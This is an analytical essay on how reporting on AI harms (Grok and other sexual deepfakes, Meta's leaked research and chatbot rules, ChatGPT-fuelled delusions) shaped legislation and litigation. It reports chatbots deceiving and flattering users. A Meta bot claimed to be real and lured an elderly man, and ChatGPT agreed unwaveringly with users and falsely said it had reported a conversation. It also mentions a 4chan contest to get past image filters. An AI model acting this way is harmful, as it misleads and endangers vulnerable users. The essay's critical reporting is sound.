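Most victims of deepfakes were people depicted in sexual ones, but legislators were mostly paying attention to other harms. When the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, it concentrated on elections and national security. A few weeks earlier, a video of Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her sound drunk, had spread, although it was made without AI.

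Older laws on intimate images were also poorly suited to deepfakes. England had made it a crime in 2015 to share private sexual photographs without consent, but the statute excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Many American state laws were likewise written for real photographs. Federal law shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, and the people who made deepfakes were usually anonymous and often abroad. A determined legislature could overcome some of these obstacles. Virginia extended its law to deepfakes in July 2019, and a few months later California gave victims a right to sue.

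### Four waves of coverage

| Wave | Victims in the news | What companies did | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Actors, then private women | Reddit closed the deepfakes forum | Virginia and California changed their laws |
| 2023 | Schoolgirls in Spain and the United States | Very little | A Spanish court put 15 minors on probation; US legislators drafted bills |
| January 2024 | Taylor Swift | X blocked searches for her name; Microsoft changed its image generator | The White House expressed alarm; senators introduced a bill |
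| December 2025 to January 2026 | Women and children on X | X restricted its chatbot, Grok | Several governments opened investigations; the EU added a ban to a pending bill |

The 2023 cases became public largely because families spoke out. In Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, more than 20 girls learned that boys had passed around fake nudes of them. Miriam Al Adib, whose daughter was one of the girls, told her large Instagram following, and the international press took up the story. A few weeks later Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old in New Jersey, began campaigning after boys at her school made similar pictures. Reporters had not uncovered these cases, but their coverage provided evidence that the local complaints were part of a pattern.

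404 Media, a news site founded by Cole and other former Motherboard journalists, traced the Swift images to a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women and found that members were using Designer, a free Microsoft tool. The network analysis firm Graphika then traced the images further back, to a game on the message board 4chan in which users tried to get past image generators' filters, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*. BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that one image stayed on X for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views.

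Microsoft strengthened Designer's protections within days, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported. The site was describing its own influence, but the sequence of events is persuasive. The reporters had named a particular product that its owner could fix. The fix did not affect open-source generators, because no owner can change every copy of them.

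Swift was not the public figure whom that 4chan community targeted most often, according to Graphika, but her fame produced a Senate bill in less than a week. The bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue, and its sponsors cited the Swift images when they announced it. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not take it up before the session ended. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, during the Grok affair.

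### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. X users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and the bot would post the result publicly. Requests multiplied after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for *The New York Times*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

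Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated the total at about three million.

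The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain. The group found 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Even 19,000 images would be a very large number of crimes in many countries.

Both estimates counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes. They came out on 22 January, after X had restricted the feature twice and Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, so they did not trigger the first official responses. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, had reported users' complaints by 3 January, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) followed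 two days later with an analysis of 20,000 images. Officials could also see the images on X themselves. The *Times* gave them an estimate of the scale to cite, and the papers for a House Judiciary Committee meeting on 4 February include its article.

X's restrictions applied to Grok's public account. When the *Times* published, users could still make sexual images in private through Grok's own app and website.

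### Following the money

Other reporters investigated who profited. In 2023 NBC News showed that people could find sexual deepfakes through Google and pay for them by Visa or Mastercard. The following year *The Guardian* investigated ClothOff, the app used in Almendralejo. The newspaper named people in Belarus linked to the app and traced its payments to a company registered in London.

Prosecutors have had some success against the sites, though less against their owners. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024, after a deputy in his office read about schoolboys using them. By the following summer, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories urged payment companies to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes.

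MrDeepfakes was one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, with 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. It closed in May 2025. Days later, Bellingcat, the CBC and two Danish outlets identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind it. Their inquiries may have hastened the closure, but the site blamed the loss of a crucial service provider.

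Such gains can disappear quickly, as happened with advertising. In January 2025 Alexios Mantzarlis found thousands of advertisements for one nudification app on Facebook and Instagram. A senator wrote to Meta, and in June the company sued the app's operator in Hong Kong. In December 2026 Mantzarlis again found advertisements on Meta, this time for the platform behind a leading nudification site.

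### The Take It Down Act

Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her in October 2023. Snapchat left the pictures up for almost nine months and removed them only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with Berry and Mani beside them. The sponsors cited the girls' experiences far more than any newspaper investigation. The bill's main remedy addressed Berry's complaint about how long the pictures had stayed up.

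The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It does not ban nudification apps. Melania Trump campaigned for the Act, large technology companies endorsed it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up their removal procedures.

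Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the 48-hour removal rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that platforms with so little time would delete lawful material, including journalism and consensual pornography, and that the Act does not penalise false requests. Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to criminalise image abuse, welcomed the new criminal offence but opposed the removal rule.

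Supporters replied that a request must be signed and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, and that victims cannot wait while a company deliberates. The second reply is stronger, because the most viewed Swift image reached 45 million views in about a third of the time the Act allows. But the deadline can then be too late for a viral image even though it leaves too little time to review a disputed one carefully.

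### Britain's offences

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 2022 that the offence of sharing intimate images should cover altered ones. Parliament adopted the idea in the Online Safety Act of October 2023, and the offence took effect on 31 January 2024. The Swift images, which had begun to spread less than a week earlier, did not prompt the law, because its text was already three months old and the recommendation 18 months old.

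Making a deepfake without sharing it remained legal. A woman using the name Jodie, whose friend had posted fakes of her, campaigned to change this with the group Not Your Porn, the law professor Clare McGlynn and *Glamour* magazine. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, took up their case, and a June 2025 law made it an offence to create such an image or to ask someone else to create one.

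The government had still not brought that offence into force when the Grok images appeared. Ministers brought it into force within about a month, citing Grok. They also promised to outlaw nudification tools, a plan they had announced in December 2025, before the scandal. Coverage of Grok therefore seems to have affected the timing of British law much more than its content.

### How the ban entered the AI Act

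In the EU, the Grok affair influenced the content of the law as well. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, initially contained no ban on nudification. In mid-January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to confirm that the Act already prohibited nudification apps, according to Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026). Others wanted to add a ban to the Omnibus. Two committees approved one on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, Eunews reported, and the full Parliament did so later that month by 569 to 45.

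The member states wanted a ban too, and negotiators agreed on one in May. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that members had perceived "a lacuna in the law" and saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) similarly pointed out that the EU's rules for platforms mainly address how such images spread. A 2024 EU directive does require member states to criminalise sharing the images, but they have until June 2027 to do so.

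Koever (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the apps had caused scandals for years, but that Grok probably drew the most public attention. The Omnibus also had to pass quickly to postpone the high-risk duties before August. The attention and the deadline together created a policy window in Kingdon's sense. Without Grok, the EU might well have banned the apps eventually, but probably not in 2026.

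The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or the person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it applies to selling a system for this purpose, selling one without reasonable safety measures and using one to make such images. The ban therefore includes general chatbots if their safeguards are too weak.

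A picture of a woman in a bikini may not meet that definition, so many of the Grok images that caused the outcry could fall outside the ban. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines about how the ban applies.

### Numbers, identity or an easy remedy

The number of victims does little to explain when policymakers responded. In 2020 the company Sensity found that a Telegram bot had been used to create fake nude images of more than 100,000 women, most of them private individuals. The main official response was an inquiry by Italy's data protection authority. In 2024, within days of sexual deepfakes of one singer spreading online, the White House had commented and senators were drafting legislation.

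Victims' identities affected how quickly officials spoke, but the bill that cited Swift stalled. The first federal law was the bill presented alongside two schoolgirl victims. Teenage victims are hard to blame, and legislators could picture their own daughters in the same position. Some legislators had been targets of deepfakes themselves, including Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who pushed for the EU ban.

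Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that one in six women in that parliament were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The figure includes women whose names merely appeared in search records for pages that may never have held a fake. The researchers found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. The study came out in October 2026, after the ban had passed.

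What became law seems to have depended most on how easily people could agree on it. Hardly any politician or large company wants to defend a nudification app. Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the Omnibus in the European Parliament, said the cost to most AI providers would be minimal because they already blocked such images, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. A ban on welfare risk scores, by contrast, would have forced governments to give up tools they used themselves.

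### The first days of the EU ban

Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply. Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz reported that the ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman to avoid using a real woman's picture. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The test does not prove a breach, because the ban protects real people, but the sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to say they have consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators test with real images that people have donated.

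Schilling compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras", according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Green party complained that Austria, Schilling's own country, had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and on its first day the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about the apps on their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but Clearview has shown that a company with no presence in Europe can ignore European fines.

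Open-source models are even harder to regulate because anyone can run one at home. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers liable for every misuse of their models, since this could cripple open research and leave the market to the biggest companies. The new rules partly address this objection by treating a person who removes a model's safeguards as the provider of a new system. That protects the original developer, but regulators still have to find whoever changed the model.

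Nudification sites have a weakness that Clearview lacks, because they depend on search engines, web hosts and card payment companies to reach the public. Shultz and colleagues want the law to impose duties on those companies. They also note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, while the EU, which has banned the tools, sets no deadline for removing the images.

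## Leaked documents from Meta in 2021 and 2025

Anyone with an X account could see Grok digitally undress women, but other AI harms appear first in a company's internal research or rules, and outsiders may learn of them only if an employee leaks the documents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had two important leaks of this kind. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave *The Wall Street Journal* internal studies of Instagram's effect on teenagers and of the machine-learning system that selects posts for Facebook users. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say, including to children. Jeff Horwitz reported on both leaks, first for the *Journal* and then for Reuters.

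### What Haugen copied

Haugen joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages on her screen. They included research reports, slides and staff discussions, many from an internal network that ordinary employees could read.

She also took the material to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees what companies tell investors. Federal law protects people who report to the commission, but staff at AI companies may have no such protection if they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

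The *Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021. The series covered subjects including special treatment for celebrities and human traffickers' use of Facebook. Two articles, one on teenage girls and one on the ranking of posts, were about the effects of the company's own design.

### How strong was the Instagram research?

An internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a 2020 presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

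Some of the research behind the article relied on interviews with 40 teenagers and diaries they kept. An online survey covered about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain. In 2021 the company also surveyed tens of thousands of users and matched their answers with data on what they had seen and how long they had spent on the app.

Facebook replied in late September and published two of the slide decks with its own notes. It pointed out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. On 11 of 12 difficulties, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse, with body image the exception. The company added that only about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

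Facebook was right about the denominators, which its own slide had presented misleadingly. But 1% is not a reassuring figure for an app this popular. The *Journal* reported that about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, and 1% of them would be 220,000. That calculation assumes the survey was representative, which nobody has shown.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers asked teenagers to judge what caused their feelings. A girl may blame Instagram for unhappiness she would have felt anyway, or fail to notice an effect it did have. An experiment can address this problem, and Facebook had started one in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The study became public only in November 2025, through court filings by school districts suing the company. Meta said it had ended the work because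 the method was flawed. The experiment also can't confirm the claim about girls on Instagram, because it tested only the effects of leaving Facebook.

### The ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its software predicted how people would respond to a post and gave each kind of response a value. A like was worth one point, a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30. The software then adjusted the total according to how close the people involved were.

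Leaving that adjustment aside, a photograph that 100 people like earns 100 points, while a post that provokes ten angry replies earns 300. Facebook therefore shows the post more widely, even though far fewer people responded to it. The formula scores an argument the same way as a friendly conversation.

Facebook presented the change to its ranking formula as good for users' well-being, but its own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed fixes, but according to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want a broad change that would noticeably reduce interactions. The company replied that partisan division was older than Facebook and that any ranking method would sometimes promote objectionable posts.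 By then it had softened the formula for political and health content.

This research is good evidence of what staff had noticed and what managers rejected. It is much weaker evidence that the formula made whole countries angrier, since political parties had other reasons to use negative messaging and did so outside Facebook too.

### From Haugen's testimony to the settlement of 2026

The company was already under pressure over children before the leak. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked it to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for under-13s. In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg for the company's research on young people's mental health and received a six-page letter that did not include the studies.

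Facebook paused the children's version on 27 September, less than two weeks after the *Journal*'s article. Haugen testified on 5 October before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Blackburn was the senior Republican. The two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would respond by removing lawful material, especially on sexuality and gender. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended, and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

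The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the first *Journal* article, so the leak cannot have prompted it. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems created. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, while members were still amending the text. The final version also required platforms to assess the risk of serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Her evidence may have contributed to that addition, though members had heard the same argument from others.

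The clearest consequences came through the courts. State attorneys general began a joint investigation in 2021. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the investigation to newspaper reports, first by the *Journal*, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. The states sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing addictive features and hiding what it knew about them.

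Two other cases reached juries first. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Newsday, 2026). State investigators had built much of that case themselves, using decoy accounts. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Her lawyers included a firm whose founder has said that Haugen's disclosures led him to start it.

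The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled in its second week. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main competitors adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the deal on the day it became public. Meta has denied the states' allegations.

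Some of the settlement's terms closely match the 2021 research. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists bans on showing under-18s the number of likes on posts and on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, which both address how teenagers compare themselves with others. Under-18s will also get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and the option of a feed not personalised by an algorithm. That option is the term closest to the ranking story, and adults do not get it. Here too, harm to children led to binding rules, while the political anger that the *Journal* had described in the same week led to very few in the United States.

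Haugen's leak probably brought the states' lawsuits forward and supplied their main argument. The states might have sued without her, since they were already worried about Instagram and children and could demand documents themselves. But their case rested on a gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public, and her documents were the first good public evidence of such a gap.

Later insiders added evidence that Haugen did not have. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the Oakland jury that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta acknowledged (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). The *Journal* had reported one of these findings when Béjar first went public in 2023, that about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform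 in the previous week. Unlike the one-in-three slide, this figure directly measured how often users had a harmful experience.

The leak also seems to have made Meta more secretive. After 2021, lawyers were to use attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of court, to shield sensitive research, and researchers were to avoid phrases such as "violates the law", according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in *Google’s Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied a cover-up when lawyers at the Oakland trial asked him about legal edits to a report on teenage safety, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. The judge in that case raised concerns about Meta's use of privilege. A company that expects leaks may study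 less or write less down, which would leave future whistleblowers like Haugen with fewer documents to disclose.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

By 2025 Meta had put chatbots into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, open to users aged 13 and over. Some of them, often called companion chatbots, have made-up personalities and talk like friends or romantic partners. On 14 August that year Horwitz published two articles about them, which appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Reuters did not say who had shown it the document on which the articles were based.

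The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved response, the bot described guiding a child to a bed. In another, it told a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". But the rules prohibited bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

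Other passages, unrelated to children, allowed a bot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. They also allowed a bot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people", under an exception to the ban on hate speech.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, so the reporting changed the policy before the story was published. Meta left in place the rules that let bots give false information and flirt with adults. It had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it had no comment on the passage about race.

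The second article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and was often confused. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, told him several times that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there in March 2025 and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the whole transcript, about a thousand words long. It supports their account well, because it shows that the bot proposed the meeting and that he kept asking whether she was real. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that the bot was still suggesting dates.

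### What a leaked document can prove

Horwitz and colleagues had reported much of this at the *Journal* in April 2025, when they held hundreds of test conversations and found that Meta's bots would engage in sexual role-play with users registered as minors. Meta called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Companies can usually make this objection to a reporter's tests because the reporter chose the prompts, but Meta could not make it about its own rulebook, since its staff had written the examples and senior people had approved them.

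Leaked documents are especially damaging when a company claims that it did not know about a harm or that its system malfunctioned. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said in August 2025 that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that the people running Meta had adopted guidelines that authorised "grooming". Such documents also matter in court, because consumer protection law punishes deception and a state has a stronger case if it can show what a company knew when it reassured the public. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with others could be good for mental health, without mentioning the slides on body image.

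Meta's remaining defence in 2025 was that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". This is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. It is possible, though unlikely, that nobody read all 200 pages closely, which would be a failure of review.

The rules do not show how many children had such conversations, or whether any did. "Acceptable" meant that staff would not mark an answer as a violation, not that they trained the bots to produce it. According to the document, its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In April, Meta had said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbot responses it sent to under-18s over 30 days. That is 2,000 in every 10 million responses, but Meta did not give the total number, so the percentage is little guide to how many children were involved.

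Leaks are also selective, and readers cannot check what was left out. Haugen chose which pages to photograph, and reporters chose which of those to describe. Meta could have responded by publishing everything, but it released only two slide decks in 2021 and declined to give Reuters its revised chatbot rules.

### Letters, inquiries and where they stand

The day after the Reuters articles, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the chatbot rules and the names of those who had approved them. He referred to the reports in his first sentence, an unusually direct link between a news story and an official inquiry into AI.

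On 19 August, ten senators from both parties, including Hawley, followed with a letter that cited both articles in its footnotes (U.S. Senate, 2025). On 25 August, Skrmetti and his colleagues wrote to Meta and about a dozen other companies, admitting that government had been too slow to address the harm social media did to children and promising not to repeat the mistake (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). This is some evidence that the first leak, and the long litigation after it, made officials quicker to respond to the second.

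The announcement from Tennessee accused Meta of approving "sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight". This slightly exaggerated the Reuters story by combining two separate rules, both indefensible. In the passages Reuters quoted, the eight-year-old appears in an example about praising a child's body, while the rule permitting romantic talk gives no age.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Meta on 8 September to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He had made the same request two years earlier, and Meta had not acted on it (Markey, 2025). His concern therefore predated the leak, which gave him much better evidence for it.

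On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began an inquiry by asking Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers, Fortune (2025) reported. The inquiry might well have happened without Reuters's reporting, because it covered several companies that the leak did not concern, and families had already sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers.

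Parents described such cases at a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee in mid-September. Zuckerberg declined to testify. Hawley then widened his inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Within five weeks of the leak, the inquiry's focus had moved from one company's rules to chatbots and children in general.

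More than a year later, these steps have produced little that binds Meta. Meta gave Hawley some of the material he had asked for, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, but his inquiry does not appear to have led to a public report. He and Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to bar companion chatbots for minors. The attorneys general's letter was a warning without legal force. Their settlement with Meta a year later was an obvious chance to act on it, but none of the terms California listed concerns chatbots, probably because the lawsuit began before the problem emerged. Two months after the deal, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

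The FTC's inquiry was a study, in which companies must answer questions but are not accused of anything. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) reported that the agency opened a further investigation in autumn 2026 into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over consumer and safety risks. It is unclear how this investigation relates to the study.

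Meta's responses went further than official ones. By the end of August 2025, the company had said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders or romance. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta added parental supervision to its Meta AI app in October. The suspension gave Markey much of what he had wanted since 2023, but Meta can end it at any time.

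### Which passages officials took up

The chatbot rules are an unusually good test of which harms reach the policy agenda, because Reuters reported the passages on children, medicine and race in the same article, from the same document. The evidence for each was equally good. Reuters also mentioned all three in its opening sentence, so an official who read only that sentence would have known about each.

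| Official step in 2025 | Children | False medical information | Demeaning statements about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 15 August | Main subject | "Medical advice" appears in two requests for documents | No |
| U.S. Senate letter, 19 August | Main subject | Misinformation in general only | No, but mentions sex, disability and religion |
| 44 states, as announced by the Tennessee Attorney General, 25 August | Main subject | No | No |
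| Markey, 8 September | Main subject | No | No |
| FTC inquiry, as reported by Fortune, 11 September | Main subject | No | No |
| Covering letter from Senator Josh Hawley's office, 18 September | Main subject | No | No |

All six steps were about children. One also included a question about medical advice, and none mentioned the passage on race. Markey's four sets of questions are all about minors, even though the headline of the Reuters article he cites in a footnote includes the words "offer false medical info". The ten senators objected to statements demeaning people for their sex, disability or religion but, for reasons that are unclear, left out race, the example in the article.

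Six documents are a small sample, and they are not independent, since Hawley wrote two and signed a third. Still, the pattern is too lopsided to be an accident. One reason is surely that the passages on children were the most shocking. Another is that American law gives officials several ways to act against a company that exposes children to sexual material, but the constitution protects a great deal of false or insulting speech, and it is unsettled how far that protection extends to a chatbot. Party politics probably mattered too. Republicans had spent years accusing Meta of policing opinions too strictly, and a demand for tighter limits on what its software may argue about race could easily have split a coalition that agreed about children.

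Officials concentrated on the one set of rules that Meta had already withdrawn, and put much less pressure on the company over the rules it had kept. This doesn't show that they chose the wrong harm, because nobody knows how many people received dangerous medical advice from Meta's chatbots, and nobody outside the company knows how many children the chatbots flirted with.

Wongbandue's death also received little attention, although it was the only death in the two articles that involved a Meta chatbot. The ten senators cited it in a footnote to a sentence about "disastrous consequences" in a paragraph about children. None of their 11 questions concerned confused or elderly adults, or asked Meta to stop its bots from claiming to be real when talking to such people. Legislators have continued to focus on the young. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026,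 according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

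## Reader accounts of ChatGPT, delusion and suicide

Most of the early evidence that OpenAI's ChatGPT could feed delusions came from users and their families, whereas Meta's chatbot rules reached the press from inside the company. In spring 2025, users began writing to technology reporters at *The New York Times* about hidden truths they thought the chatbot had shown them. Some believed it had become conscious, while others believed they had made a great discovery and had to warn the world.

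### How messages from strangers became evidence

Many of the messages went to Kashmir Hill, who had exposed Clearview AI, and some of the senders wrote to her because ChatGPT had suggested it. It described her to users as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. This is probably because chatbots often name a reporter known for covering AI when a user asks whom to alert about a secret involving AI.

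#NotMyDebt had invited people to describe their Robodebt letters, whereas these accounts arrived unasked, which affected who sent them. A man who thinks he has found a way to break the internet has an urgent reason to contact a newspaper. Someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to stop seeing friends does not. The messages therefore probably overrepresent grand discoveries and underrepresent quieter kinds of harm.

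A message of this kind proves little by itself, because a deluded writer may also be wrong about what the chatbot said. But ChatGPT stores its conversations, and users can export them. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, gave the *Times* the full record of three weeks in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a formula that could break the internet. He had written about 90,000 words and the chatbot more than a million. For an article in August 2025, Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman asked a mathematician about the formula and had a psychiatrist read parts of the exchange. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later checked 200 of the chatbot's messages to Brooks with automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). More than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with him.

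A chat log is excellent evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but not of whether it was true. ChatGPT convinced Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, that he lived in a simulation, then wrote that it had done the same to 12 other people, which it had no way to check. It also wrote to Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. Such confessions are very quotable, and readers can easily mistake them for admissions by the company.

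Relatives can describe what a chat log leaves out, including whether the person was already ill. Alexander Taylor, a Florida man whom police shot dead in April 2025, had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a chatbot character he loved. His father told Hill that his son had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Medical records can confirm such a diagnosis and show when a breakdown happened, but reporters can see them only if the patient or family agrees. When they can't see them, police files sometimes provide other evidence. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes the case of Juliana, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. A police analysis of her phone showed that chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to AI characters, had sent her sexual messages she had not invited, and at first she had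 asked them to stop.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that by November 2025 the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not explain how they checked each case or what they counted as a crisis, so the total is weaker evidence than a single case with a full transcript. To find out what OpenAI had known, they instead interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

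### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

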